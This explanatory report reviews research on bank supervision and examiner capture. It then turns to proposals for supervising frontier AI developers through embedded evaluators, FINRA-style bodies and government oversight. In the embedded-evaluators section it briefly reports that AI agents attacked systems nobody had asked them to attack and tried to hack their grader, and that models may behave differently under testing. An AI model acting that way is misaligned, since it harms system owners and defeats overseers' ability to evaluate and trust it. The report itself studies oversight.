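The move is useful evidence because it was unrelated to the associations' condition. Usually, as Manela (2018) noted in discussing the study, a bad economy can increase risk and reduce supervision at the same time, and riskier banks may attract more supervision. Texas had a property boom, but commercial banks in the region, which had other supervisors, showed no similar pattern. An earlier draft, *The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2017), reports that the additional risk-taking stopped once the authorities brought in examiners and supervisors from other parts of the country.

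The episode also helps separate finding problems from acting on them. At the time, federal examiners checked the associations' books but had no authority to demand changes. Supervisors, a separate group, judged the quality of loans and pressed directors to fix problems. After the move, examinations became less frequent, but supervisors nearly disappeared. The examiners' findings probably did little to restrain an association when almost nobody was left to act on them.

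This was an extreme case, though, because more than three-quarters of the staff left just after Congress had allowed associations to make kinds of investment that were new to them. It is good evidence that having almost no supervision is dangerous, but a poor guide to the effect of smaller cuts, such as the one the Federal Reserve reportedly plans.

### The biggest banks in a district

Smaller differences in attention depend on where a company is located. The Federal Reserve has 12 districts, and each regional Reserve Bank watches the largest companies in its district most closely. A company with $20 billion in assets might be the second largest in one district and the fifteenth in another. Liberty Street Economics (2016), the New York Fed's research blog, reported that the five largest companies in a district received 15–50% more hours of supervision than companies of similar size elsewhere.

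In *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance*, Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser (2020) matched such companies with similar ones that ranked lower in their own districts. Those that received more attention had less risky loans and suffered less when the industry did badly. A 2019 version of the paper estimates that their share of bad loans was about 15–25% lower than that of their matches. It also estimates that 20% more supervisory hours were associated with 9–10% less volatile earnings, which made the company safer by about as much as an extra 1.5–2 percentage points of capital would have.

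The companies did not grow more slowly or earn less. Stricter supervision did reduce lending in the other studies, but those measured the effect of a worse rating, which can restrict a company directly, and one of them measured it during a crisis. An examiner who spends more time at a company may improve its risk management without lowering its rating.

Hirtle and colleagues concede that they can't rule out every other explanation. A company that dominates its region may have a valuable business to protect, and so take fewer risks however closely it is supervised. The researchers also can't tell what the supervisors did with the additional hours. Managers may have listened more to their own risk officers, or supervisors may have passed on good practice from other companies.

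### What the studies can't settle

About 94% of the banks rated 4 did not fail in the next three years. Some recovered because examiners made them raise capital or stop a bad line of lending, and others may never have been in danger. Both groups appear in the data as false alarms, and ratings alone can't separate them. The studies based on ratings also omit most of what supervisors do between examinations. Tomy points out that a strict examiner probably also does more behind the scenes, so meetings and private warnings may account for part of the apparent effect of a rating.

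Outsiders can't easily check these findings because they would need the same confidential ratings or records of staff hours to rerun the calculations. Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser (2016), in *How Does Supervision Affect Banks?*, acknowledge that much supervisory work is difficult for outsiders to measure because it happens out of sight. Of the 12 people who wrote the four main studies, 11 worked for the Federal Reserve at the time. The exception is Verner, at MIT, whose two co-authors work at Reserve Banks.

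Research by Federal Reserve employees can still be correct, and some of its findings are unflattering, such as the finding that a public formula predicts bank failures further in the future better than examiners do. But because the Fed controls the data, it can also influence which questions researchers ask, and outsiders cannot tell whether it has discouraged studies that might embarrass it.

The evidence on failure also comes mostly from small community banks whose borrowers stopped repaying, the typical failure in the records of Correia, Luck and Verner. Examiners have seen hundreds of these failures, and overdue loans are a familiar warning. Silicon Valley Bank's losses came from interest rates instead. Correia, Luck and Verner warn that supervision may work differently at large and complex banks. Their comparison of strict and lenient examiners leaves out every bank with more than $10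 billion in assets, and large banks fail too rarely to repeat the test on them.

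## Whether closeness and job prospects make examiners lenient

Federal examiners grade banks more harshly than state examiners do, and within the Federal Reserve some examiners are consistently tougher than others. These differences don't prove capture, because the tougher examiners may be the ones who are wrong, and if some examiners are too lenient, the reason may not be the banks' influence. The evidence that examiners differ is strong, but there is less evidence that the lenient ones misjudge banks, and very little that the banks' influence is the cause.

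### State and federal examiners at the same banks

A bank can choose its supervisor by choosing its charter, so a gap between state and federal grades could reflect differences between the banks as well as between the examiners. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) avoided this problem by comparing the grades that state and federal examiners gave the same bank as they alternated on a fixed schedule between 1996 and 2010.

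Federal examiners made 62% of all downgrades and 69% of downgrades to a 3 or worse; state examiners made the rest. State examiners also made 55% of the upgrades, partly undoing the federal examiners' downgrades. On average, a bank's rating worsened by about 0.07 of a grade at its first federal examination and improved by about 0.05 at the next state one.

These changes look tiny because most ratings stay the same from one examination to the next. The gap was about a third of the standard deviation of a single bank's rating over time. It was widest for Management, the component that leaves examiners the most discretion. The true gap may be larger, because some banks began adjusting their reported expenses and bad loans in the two quarters before federal examiners arrived.

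Agarwal and colleagues tested whether federal or state examiners were right by looking at what happened to the banks. In states with a wider gap between the harsher federal ratings and the state ratings, more banks failed, banks had repaid less of the government's 2008 rescue money, and the FDIC sold failed banks' assets at deeper discounts. When the gap at an individual bank was one standard deviation wider, that bank was also 40% more likely to end up with a poor rating of 4 or 5.

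The result for individual banks is less convincing than it looks because examiners assign the 4s and 5s, and a federal examiner who was hard on a bank last time may be hard on it again. The state figures don't have this problem, but states with many failures may differ in other ways, and Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that interpreting these patterns as causal requires further assumptions. Still, the measures all suggest that state examiners were too slow to downgrade weak banks.

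### Why state examiners were softer

Agarwal and colleagues then asked why the gap was wider in some states than in others. They tested three explanations: state officials wanted to protect the local economy, lacked skill or money, or were corrupt or captured. The table gives the main results. Its percentages correspond to a one-standard-deviation difference in the measure.

| Possible cause | Measure | Gap between federal and state grades |
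|---|---|---|
| Local economy | Higher unemployment | About 50% wider |
| Local economy | Slower growth in house prices | About 20% wider |
| Lack of skill | Fewer examiners leaving for jobs in finance | About 25% wider |
| Lack of skill | Less spending on training | About 10% wider |
| Lack of money or staff | Budget and number of examiners, relative to the banks supervised | No clear relationship |
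| Corruption | Convictions of public officials, rankings of state integrity | No clear relationship |
| Several possible | Larger bank | About 30% wider |

State examiners were most lenient when jobs were scarce. Marriner Eccles wanted a similar policy in the 1930s. Such leniency benefits banks, but officials may sincerely believe it also serves the public.

*Inconsistent Regulators* reports "no support for the corruption hypothesis", but its measures of corruption cover a whole state government, and a state with few convicted officials may still have a banking department that is too friendly with bankers. The result for large banks is also hard to interpret, because large banks employ more people and are harder to understand, but they also pay higher fees to the state agency and can more easily switch to a national charter. An agency that goes easy on its biggest fee-payer to keep it from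 leaving is responding to the industry's influence, even if nobody has promised anyone a job.

The number of examiners leaving for finance is even harder to interpret, because Agarwal and colleagues use it to test two theories at once. They treat departures as a sign both that a state's examiners are capable and that jobs in finance are open to them. States with more departures were stricter, which they count as evidence against capture. But the examiners in those states could be both more capable and more tempted to be lenient, in which case the result shows only that ability had the larger effect.

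### Jobs at banks

In the nineteenth century, Comptrollers of the Currency complained about losing examiners to banks, but they also thought that the examiners' training benefited the country's many small banks. Economists now have a similar disagreement about this revolving door, with two competing theories. In the bargain theory, examiners are lenient now in the hope of a job later. In the schooling theory, banks hire examiners because they understand complicated rules, so examiners gain by being experts and perhaps by being strict.

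The theories make different predictions about when examiners leave. If banks reward leniency, fewer examiners should move to banks while their agencies are strict. If banks pay for expertise, strict periods should attract recruits who want the training and make it easier for trained staff to leave. Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, tested these predictions with the online CVs of about 34,000 people who had worked for a banking agency. They measured strictness by counting the most severe public enforcement orders in each state and year.

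When enforcement was heavier, more people joined the agencies and slightly more left for the private sector. The increase in arrivals was about six times the increase in departures. The pattern held when Lucca and colleagues compared states within the same year, so national booms and recessions do not explain it.

This counts against the bargain theory as an account of the whole system, but it can't rule out individual bargains. One examiner might spare a bank and get a job there in a year when the agency punished dozens of others. The sample is also imprecise, because more than half of the CVs came from people who had worked for the Federal Reserve, which employs many people who have never examined a bank. Lucca and colleagues call their evidence "naïve to some extent" and leave open what happens between individual examiners and banks.

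Banks' later behaviour provides a different test. In *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators*, Shive and Forster (2017) studied executives whom financial firms hired from regulators between 2001 and 2015. They found a former regulator among the directors or senior executives of 31% of 994 listed firms, a figure cited in *Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies*. On the day a hire was announced, the firm's shares rose by an average of 0.6% more than the industry's. The new executives also earned more than others in similar jobs.

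Both theories can explain why investors were pleased, since a firm might profit from favours or from expertise. But in the quarter after the hire, the firm-specific part of its share-price volatility fell by about 7.5% of its average, and the firm borrowed less relative to its size. A firm that had gained leniency from the hire would have been free to take more risk. The fall did not occur when the executive came from an agency that did not regulate the firm. Shive and Forster think that many firms hired former regulators because they needed to manage risk better, perhaps after an agency had told them to.

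Shive and Forster also found little sign that agencies were gentler with these firms in the two years before or after the hire. However, they could see only public actions. Most supervisory measures are confidential, so an examiner could do a bank many favours without affecting these figures. They conclude only that any bargains that occur are not flagrant. Another limitation is that they studied top executives, whereas most examiners who join a bank take less senior jobs.

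Tarullo doubts the bargain theory because he thinks banks would rather hire someone rigorous than a "yes man". He accepts that some individual supervisors are captured but does not think this explains much of the system's weakness. His argument about hiring is reasonable, but examiners act on what they believe banks want. An examiner who thinks banks hold grudges may be lenient, even if rigor would have impressed them.

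A better test would follow individual officials. Lucca and colleagues mention a 1986 study of the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates broadcasting and telephone companies. Commissioners who later worked in the industry had shifted their votes towards it in their final year. A similar study of bank examiners could compare the grades departing examiners gave their future employers with those colleagues gave the same banks. The Federal Reserve has the necessary ratings, and its researchers have already tracked how individual examiners grade different companies.

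The schooling theory isn't wholly reassuring either. If banks pay for expertise in complicated rules, officials have a reason to keep the rules complicated. That would support the bankers' complaint that supervision is too demanding, and the same revolving door would be the cause.

### Closeness without a bargain

Cultural capture doesn't involve a job offer that researchers can trace, so most of the evidence for it is what examiners say about their colleagues. Beim's interviewees and Segarra described deference at the New York Fed. In 2024 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, heard similar complaints about the FDIC. American Banker's *FDIC should rotate bank examiners to prevent 'capture'* (2026) reports that examiners told the GAO of potentially inappropriate informal meetings and of managers who overrode their assessments without consulting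 the team. Like the New York accounts, these give only one side, but they come from a different agency more than ten years later.

Such accounts are hard to turn into a measurement because an examiner who spends years with a bank learns more about it as well as becoming friendly with its managers. Suppose an examiner who has spent four years at a bank gives it a 2, and the examiner's replacement gives it a 3. We can't tell from the grades alone whether the newcomer saw a fault that the old examiner had learned to excuse or mistook an unusual but sound practice for a fault.

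A researcher would have to check, across many such changes of examiner, whether the newcomers' harsher grades predicted losses better than their predecessors' grades did. The changes would also have to follow a fixed timetable, because an examiner brought in because a bank is in trouble will look strict whatever their standards.

Existing studies offer only hints. Agarwal and colleagues found that states with more experienced examiners were less lenient, which is some evidence against the idea that long contact with bankers makes examiners lenient. But an examiner can have years of experience without having spent long at any one bank. The same study found that the leniency of state examiners relative to federal ones was greater at privately held banks than at listed ones. Closeness could explain this, since privately held banks usually have local owners, whom a state examiner is more likely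 to know. But these banks are also harder to evaluate because they have no share price.

### Rotation

The agencies have adopted safeguards without waiting for better evidence. According to a 2020 GAO report, the FDIC had identified capture as a risk and listed 11 measures against it. The best known is rotating examiners, which limits the time they have to form friendships with bank staff. Rotation also makes favours harder to hide, because a new examiner will soon read the old one's files.

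The Federal Reserve and OCC rotate the people in charge of supervising large banks every five years. The FDIC rotates its examiners-in-charge but not the case managers who oversee large banks. Case managers can overrule examiners and don't always work at the bank. In 2024 the GAO recommended that the FDIC rotate case managers too, but the FDIC disagreed, according to the GAO's summary. The GAO repeated the recommendation in June 2026, when ABA Banking Journal listed it among those that still needed attention.

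The GAO supports its case with interviews and the general principle that no single employee should have too much influence. It does not show that grades change when a bank gets a new case manager. A five-year limit may not change much anyway, because the heads of the New York Fed's teams were already moving on well before they reached it.

Rotation also loses knowledge, as JPMorgan's "London Whale" losses illustrate. In 2012 the bank's Chief Investment Office, which invested its surplus deposits, lost about $6 billion on credit derivatives. A 2014 review by the Federal Reserve's inspector general found that the New York Fed had noticed risks in the office years earlier. The New York Fed planned to examine the office's trading in 2008 and its risk management in 2010, but did neither. In a 2011 reorganisation, it lost much of its staff's knowledge of the office.

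The inspector general could not say whether an examination would have uncovered the faults that led to the losses, and also blamed competing priorities and a shortage of staff. The reorganisation was also much more disruptive than routine rotation. But it drew partly on Beim's advice on making supervisors less deferential, so a reform aimed at one weakness seems to have made another worse. An agency can reduce the loss of knowledge by moving people one at a time and having each work alongside a successor for a few months. Written notes also help, though they are better for preserving facts than suspicions.

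### Cooling-off periods

The one-year wait for senior examiners is meant to make a job offer less valuable while the examiner still has power over the bank.

A hypothetical example shows how weak this deterrent can be. Suppose a bank job pays $100,000 a year more than the agency does and the examiner expects to keep it for ten years, for a total gain of $1 million. A one-year wait costs the examiner $100,000 if no other bank offers a comparable job, and nothing if another bank offers the same pay. Beim's three-year ban on joining any bank would cost $300,000, which might change more people's behaviour but would also make recruitment harder.

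Agencies already struggle to keep their staff. Lucca and colleagues found that the median stay was six years, and that employees with advanced degrees stayed about two years less than others. About 88% of those who started in 1988 stayed at least three years, compared with 64% of those who started two decades later. If banks become safer after hiring former regulators, as Shive and Forster found, a long ban on such hiring would also keep useful people out of the banks that need them.

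No study has measured whether the one-year rule makes examiners stricter. An alternative is to let examiners leave and then recheck their recent work on the bank that hired them. This targets actual favours and takes only the reviewer's time. But the agency has to know where they have gone, and the GAO found in 2020 that the FDIC had no process for collecting that information.

### Working away from the bank

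Agencies can also move examiners out of the bank's offices, as the New York Fed did in the years before 2014. Examiners who work alongside agency colleagues have fewer chances to make friends at the bank and can learn more from those colleagues about how other banks do things.

Off-site examiners should miss some information, since examiners hear things in conversation at a bank that nobody puts in a report. The ratings evidence suggests that this loss is small, at least for ordinary companies, but it doesn't show whether off-site examiners are stricter.

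Physical distance from a bank may also protect examiners' independence less than it seems to. At the FDIC, the GAO worries about case managers, who aren't always on site. They still deal with the same bank managers for years, and can do so by telephone.

### Comparing banks

Horizontal examinations make it easier to spot a resident examiner who has come to accept a poor practice, because the visiting team has just seen how other banks handle the same issue. The team also has less reason than the resident examiner to protect its relationship with the bank.

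According to the London Whale review, a horizontal team visiting JPMorgan in 2009 recommended a full examination of the Chief Investment Office, where the losses occurred three years later. Nobody carried out the examination. Outside teams can find a problem but may still depend on the bank's regular supervisors to pursue it.

Horizontal examinations may also make a fault look normal if every bank has it. Examiners may press all banks to copy one bank's procedures, which is partly why the Federal Reserve began requiring specific approval for these examinations in 2026. That requirement spares banks some pointless demands but makes a lenient resident team harder to notice.

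For the eight largest and most complex banking groups, the Federal Reserve has a more elaborate system. Senior supervisors from several Reserve Banks sit on a committee with economists and market specialists, and five lower committees coordinate the daily work. Tarullo thinks this helps supervisors raise doubts informally, before they have to risk their reputations on them. But participants have told him that the system had become somewhat rigid even before the recent cuts. It also requires too many experienced people for the agencies to extend it to thousands of smaller banks.

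### Overlapping agencies

A bank will find it harder to get lenient treatment if two agencies examine it and either can insist on a change. The alternating schedule can also be used to test this, because many state-chartered banks had state and federal supervisors at the same time before it began. Agarwal and colleagues compared these banks with similar national banks and savings institutions for two years before and after the switch.

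After the agencies began taking turns, the banks received better ratings, reported fewer bad loans and held slightly less capital. Federal examinations had the opposite effects, so Agarwal and colleagues conclude that supervision had become softer. The banks also spent less on compliance, which was the aim of the change. Joint examination seems to be one of the better-supported protections against leniency, whatever its cause, though it duplicates work.

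Two agencies can also supervise a bank less effectively than one. If a bank can choose between them, each has a reason to be more lenient than the other. Countrywide, a large mortgage lender, moved to the Office of Thrift Supervision in 2007 after the OCC began examining its property appraisals more closely. Both that office and the FDIC were supervising Washington Mutual, a savings institution with about $300 billion in assets, when it failed in 2008. Congressional investigators attributed the failure largely to supervisors who disagreed and were late to take corrective action. Congress later abolished the Office of Thrift Supervision.

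Agencies may also fail to tell each other what they know. The New York Fed never discussed its concerns about JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office with the OCC, which supervised JPMorgan's national bank. The OCC could have examined the office when the New York Fed lacked the staff to do so.

### Outside review and dissent

An outside auditor such as the GAO has no relationship with the bank to protect and can see confidential files. The GAO reviewed protections against capture at the Federal Reserve in 2017 and at the OCC in 2019, before its two reports on the FDIC. It concluded that the Federal Reserve needed to apply its existing independence policies more effectively and that the OCC could do more about the risk of capture. The GAO sorts safeguards by whether they reduce what the industry could gain from capturing an examination, remove inducements, or encourage a culture of independence.

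For the 2024 report, the GAO interviewed 109 federal examiners, far more than a journalist could expect to reach. But the GAO mainly checks whether an agency has suitable policies and follows them. It doesn't rate the banks again itself, so it can't judge how lenient an agency is. The paperwork may also be misleading. Tarullo says that examiners who dislike an instruction from their superiors have sometimes diluted or ignored it while reporting that they had complied.

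The GAO can't force an agency to change either, as the FDIC showed when it refused to rotate its case managers. Every recommendation also takes up examiners' time, and an agency can satisfy an auditor by writing another policy that changes little.

In 2024 the GAO suggested that managers at the supervisory agencies should have to consult a large bank's examiners, for example at a vetting meeting, before changing the examiners' conclusions. A manager who wanted to help a bank would then have to give reasons in front of the people who had gathered the evidence.

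The examiners' complaints show why someone might want such a rule, but they don't show that it works. Segarra's superiors used a meeting to press her to change her mind. Consultation also takes time, as it did at Silicon Valley Bank.

An agency could instead let examiners attach a written dissent to the final report. This would not delay a decision or require anyone to agree. An inspector general could later check whether the dissenters or their managers had been right more often. The main drawback is that dissenters might hurt their careers by creating a permanent record of disagreeing with their superiors.

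### AI tools for examiners

Tarullo's most ambitious proposal is for an agency to use AI to flag problems that examiners are afraid to raise. The agency would build its own model and give it financial data, confidential supervisory information, outside assessments and the banks' own statements. The model would flag anything that looked dangerous or out of place, though a flag would not count as proof that the bank had done anything wrong. Examiners would have to investigate each flag and report what they planned to do, and their superiors would have to record whether they had approved, changed or rejected the plan.

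An examiner who pursues a hunch may annoy a superior or a bank and hurt their own career, but that risk doesn't affect whether a computer program issues a warning. A written record of the program's warnings would also discourage leniency, because an examiner who wanted to spare a bank would have to explain why a warning didn't matter. If the bank later failed, investigators could see who had dropped the warning.

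A model used by Federal Reserve staff in Washington had already indicated a possible liquidity problem at Silicon Valley Bank. Tarullo notes that nobody followed up on it, for reasons that are unclear from the public record. His proposal would have required someone to record those reasons.

False alarms could defeat the plan. Suppose 10 banks out of 1,000 have a serious hidden fault. A model that catches 8 of them and wrongly flags 5% of the sound banks will produce about 58 flags, about 50 of them false. An examiner who dismissed every flag with the same sentence would be right 86% of the time, so the agency would have to recheck a sample of dismissals to find out whether anyone had investigated. The flags would also lengthen the checklists that Tarullo already considers a problem.

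If an agency trained the model to predict examiners' past ratings, the model would learn any leniency in those ratings, including the leniency of the years before 2008 and 2023. The agency could train the model on later losses instead, but large banks fail so rarely that the model would have few examples to learn from.

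## Proposals to place supervisors inside AI companies

Tarullo would give bank examiners an AI tool. Other writers want human supervisors to oversee frontier AI developers, meaning companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that train the most capable general-purpose models. Several of these writers take bank examiners as a model, but they borrow different parts of the examiner's job. Some proposals would let officials demand information and issue orders, while others would let outsiders work at the company and use its systems without any power to make it act.

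### Officials with legal powers

Wills, in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, defines supervision as the power to gather private information combined with the power to use discretion in acting on it. A law would forbid certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless a company submitted to supervision. Supervisors would receive regular reports on safety measures and test results. They could then ask for more information, read internal documents, interview employees at any level and sit in on meetings. They would learn about new capabilities before the public did, and could watch how a company used its own unreleased models.

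At first, supervisors would mostly spread good safety practices from one company to another. If they found a serious risk, they could delay a release, order changes to a system or, in an extreme case, revoke the company's licence. Wills expects companies to cooperate because those that are open with their supervisors can hope for lighter oversight.

In a longer article, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* (2025), Wills argues that supervision is justified only if no other kind of regulation can do the job, the goal matters more than the danger of giving officials so much discretion, and supervision could achieve the goal. Wills thinks frontier AI meets all three conditions, largely because fixed rules would soon be out of date.

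Computing thresholds can become outdated quickly. SB 1047, a California bill, would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. In September 2024, the month the governor vetoed it, OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that almost certainly fell below the threshold but outperformed many frontier models at mathematics and coding. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) uses this example to argue that the law should cover large developers, not particular models. It might apply, for instance, to companies that spend more than a certain amount a year on AI research. The paper's objection also applies to the computing threshold that Wills suggests, but not to supervision itself. A supervisor with access to the whole company could examine a small but dangerous model, whichever rule had brought the company under supervision.

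Bennett builds on Wills's work in an essay on "dedicated continuous supervision". Supervision is dedicated when a team works on one company long enough to know its technology and people, and continuous when the team receives information all the time, through automated data feeds, regular meetings and unscheduled questions. Bennett thinks AI companies need this because some of the worst risks may come from models they use internally, long before any release that would prompt a test.

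Neither feature requires a permanent office at the company. British supervisors tend not to station staff at banks, while the OCC does. Bennett expects AI supervisors will need to be on site mainly to examine a model's inner workings. On site, they could study its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, without taking away a copy that somebody might steal.

Bennett would let supervisors see any evidence that a company's own safety staff rely on, or should rely on. This includes records of what models write, their step-by-step reasoning, versions of the models without safeguards and sometimes the training data. Much of it would stay confidential, since supervisors get cooperation partly by promising secrecy. Bennett follows Wills in letting supervisors prohibit, delay or undo the release of a model.

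Such close attention is expensive, but Bennett counts only three to six American companies at the frontier. In 2014 the New York Fed assigned about 21 people to each of the largest firms it supervised. Teams of that size at six AI companies would need about 126 people. If each were paid $1 million a year, one estimate of what good AI engineers earn, they would cost about $126 million a year. That is less than the hundreds of millions or billions of dollars that Ball and Ramakrishnan say developers spend on producing a single frontier system.

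Financial supervisors usually charge the firms they oversee. In *The Wall Street Journal* on 18 May, Conti-Brown, the historian of bank supervision, and Kevin Werbach, a legal scholar at the Wharton School, proposed an AI supervisor that would be funded the same way and have staff insulated from outside pressure (Conti-Brown and Werbach 2026). Fees would free the supervisor from annual budget fights in Congress. Insulating the staff has become harder since *Trump v. Slaughter* gave presidents more power to dismiss agency heads.

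### A body that the industry pays for

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers. Brokers must join and fund it, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), oversees it. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) describes how quickly the idea of copying it for AI spread. Thomas proposed an AI version in April 2026, and Google published its own proposal in June. In July Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for a similar body to be running by the end of the year. Days later, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a plan, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped to develop, for a regulator that would report to the SEC.

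Under the Google plan, companies would submit models up to 30 days before release so that the body could test them for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. Submission would be voluntary at first and later required for release in the United States. This resembles approving a product more than supervising a bank, because the tests take place at a single point, before release.

Thomas's own design is closer to supervision. The body's staff would audit a company's practices from the selection of training data to monitoring after release, and even models for internal use would have to pass safety tests. The body could order extra tests or stricter monitoring. A government agency would mostly be responsible for suspending released models and imposing large fines. The agency would also approve the body's rules and could write its own if the body stalled.

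The main attraction of these proposals is expertise. Thomas uses $1 million a year as a benchmark for hiring a good AI engineer and points out that Congress doesn't let civil servants earn that much. The Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* similarly argues that members' payments could fund evaluators and testing equipment, while the government kept the final say over binding rules.

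Thomas would raise the money through a levy on companies that sell computing power, which would pass the cost on to all their customers. No single developer would provide enough of the budget to have much leverage. Independent members would outnumber industry members on the board by two or three. FINRA's board has 12 public members and 10 from the industry. *Adapting Financial Regulation's Institutional Model for Frontier AI* would give every member company a seat, but Thomas prefers elections, partly to make it harder for one company to push through rules that suit it.

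In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy doubt that a board's composition can do so much. They compare companies that fund their own evaluators with the banks and other issuers that paid credit-rating agencies to grade their bonds before the 2008 crisis. Under their proposal, AI companies would pay for shared testing equipment, but none of their money would go to the people who define "safe". Institutions with a record of public service, such as the research organisation RAND, would do the testing.

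They also want any funding agreement to guarantee access, including to models that a company uses only internally. They write that evaluators currently see what a company chooses to show them, under a non-disclosure agreement and one release at a time.

Nguyen and colleagues would sort what evaluators learn into three tiers. Ratings would be unclassified, detailed findings would be confidential to the company, and details of dangerous capabilities would be classified. If the body published the ratings, it would depart from the practice of bank supervisors, who refuse to publish theirs. There is less reason to fear a run on an AI company, because it has no depositors, though a poor rating might lose the company customers or lower its share price. Prescott's argument about candour still applies, because publication would give a company more reason to hide its faults.

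### Evaluators inside the laboratories

Some evaluators argue that testing finished models is too late. In the 2026 OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program grading them. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final version could not have caught the problem because it arose much earlier in development. Risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every model in use, and a model may behave differently when it can tell that it is being tested. Apollo Research has an interest in the answer because it is preparing to become an embedded evaluator, but its argument about timing can be judged separately from that interest.

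The incident also helped persuade Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, to commit the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which made the commitment in September, cites the supervisors who work inside banks as a precedent. The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its models and how it trains them.

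In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed legislation that would embed evaluators in AI companies and require the companies to assess risks and submit to outside tests and audits. The government could block risky training, and a company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Evaluators would gather the information and the government would give the orders, whereas Wills would combine these two powers. Amodei's plan would work only if what the evaluators learned reached officials quickly and in enough detail to act on.

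The heads of OpenAI and SpaceX welcomed the September essay, but *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's proposals were coolly received outside Anthropic. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) asks whether the industry should police itself at all, and notes that Anthropic is currently winning the race that Amodei wants to slow down.

In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, had started work with employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. The team has six people, with company equipment and space in Anthropic's offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic says that evaluators should hold no shares in a company they assess, and that it can't publish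 everything they see because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive.

The first results show how much that exception can cover. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could say that it had done so and whether the findings depended heavily on the missing material. METR shared its broadest conclusions about risk freely. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to keep confidential details from helping rival developers move faster.

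That reason is plausible, since a detailed account of how AI speeds up research could help a rival do the same. But the redactions mean that readers have to trust METR's judgement of evidence they can't see, and METR says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Those readers still know more than a bank's investors, who may not learn that examiners have found a fault.

The episode also casts doubt on Bennett's view that supervisors would have little interest in a company's training algorithms. If the danger is that AI will improve itself too quickly, supervisors may need to see those trade secrets.

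### What officials and the public see in December 2026

In May 2026 President Trump abruptly postponed signing an order that would have increased oversight of AI, Fortune (2026) reported. An order the following month called for a voluntary framework under which the government could examine leading models before release, but disclaimed any licensing requirement. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, so outsiders can't easily tell what the government tests for or what happens when a model does badly.

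The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September, relies on private auditors. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The auditors will therefore start work before they know the standards. A company could meet both deadlines without publishing any part of an audit.

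Companies that sign the EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) report to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. Since August 2026, the AI Act has also allowed the Commission to evaluate models itself and to require a company to restrict or withdraw one. The Commission therefore has both information about companies and authority over them, as Wills recommends, but it does not dedicate a team to each company.

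California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to report to the state's Office of Emergency Services but gives that office no general power to inspect them. Reports of safety incidents and of risks from models in internal use are exempt from public-records requests, much as bank examination reports are under Exemption 8 of the federal Freedom of Information Act.

| Arrangement | What officials or outside evaluators receive | What the public sees |
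|---|---|---|
| June 2026 order | Voluntary access to leading models up to 30 days before release | The order itself, but little about how the framework operates |
| White House accord | Whatever companies show the auditors they hire | The commitments and deadlines |
| EU code | Safety plans, a report on each covered model, and reports of serious incidents within 2 to 15 days | Summaries, where publication is necessary to assess or reduce serious risks |
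| SB 53 | Summaries of risks from internal use, normally every three months, and incident reports, normally within 15 days | Safety plans, a report with each new model and, from 2027, yearly anonymised information about incidents |
| METR at Anthropic | Employee-like access | METR's conclusions, and the evidence that Anthropic has not redacted |

The public mostly learns what AI companies promise to do and what they say about their own models. METR's report is the exception because it comes from people who have looked inside a company, but the company still decides which details to remove from the report.

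### Objections to supervision

Wills concedes that wide discretion is in tension with the rule of law. Officials may treat similar companies differently, and a company may not know how to comply with a standard that its supervisor has not stated. Supervisors may also use their powers too vigorously and delay useful products.

When Anthropic released a model called Fable 5, the Commerce Department imposed export controls that forced the company to disable it, and the White House then put similar pressure on OpenAI. The government had no settled procedure for these decisions, and officials later lifted both restrictions through informal negotiations. Thomas uses the episode to argue for a formal regime in which a company could appeal to the body's board, then to the supervising agency and finally to a court. Appeals would help more with formal penalties than with a private hint to delay a release,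 which a company might obey to stay on good terms with its supervisor.

Supervisors would also be a target for spies. Hackers have already broken into the OCC, and Nguyen and colleagues expect a body with early access to every frontier model to become one of the world's most valuable espionage targets. Keeping the models' weights on company premises, as Bennett suggests, would reduce the danger but not remove it, because a supervisor's notes on how to make a model help with a biological weapon would be dangerous even without the model.

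Critics also fear mission creep. Wills wants supervisors to concentrate on the gravest risks, and Bennett worries that legislators will add privacy and discrimination to their duties. Bank examiners with long checklists had less time to look for unexpected problems. But Nguyen and colleagues want to include privacy and other public concerns from the start, because they think people won't trust a body that measures only what companies and security agencies fear. A separate regulator could handle those subjects without distracting the supervisors, but Bennett admits that keeping the two apart would be hard in practice.

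Banks have common measures of risk, but there is no agreed way to measure how safe an AI model is. Bennett thinks this strengthens the case for flexible supervision, since a fixed rule would have no reliable measure to refer to. But it also makes it harder to tell whether a supervisor's judgement is sound, and so whether supervision meets Wills's third condition.
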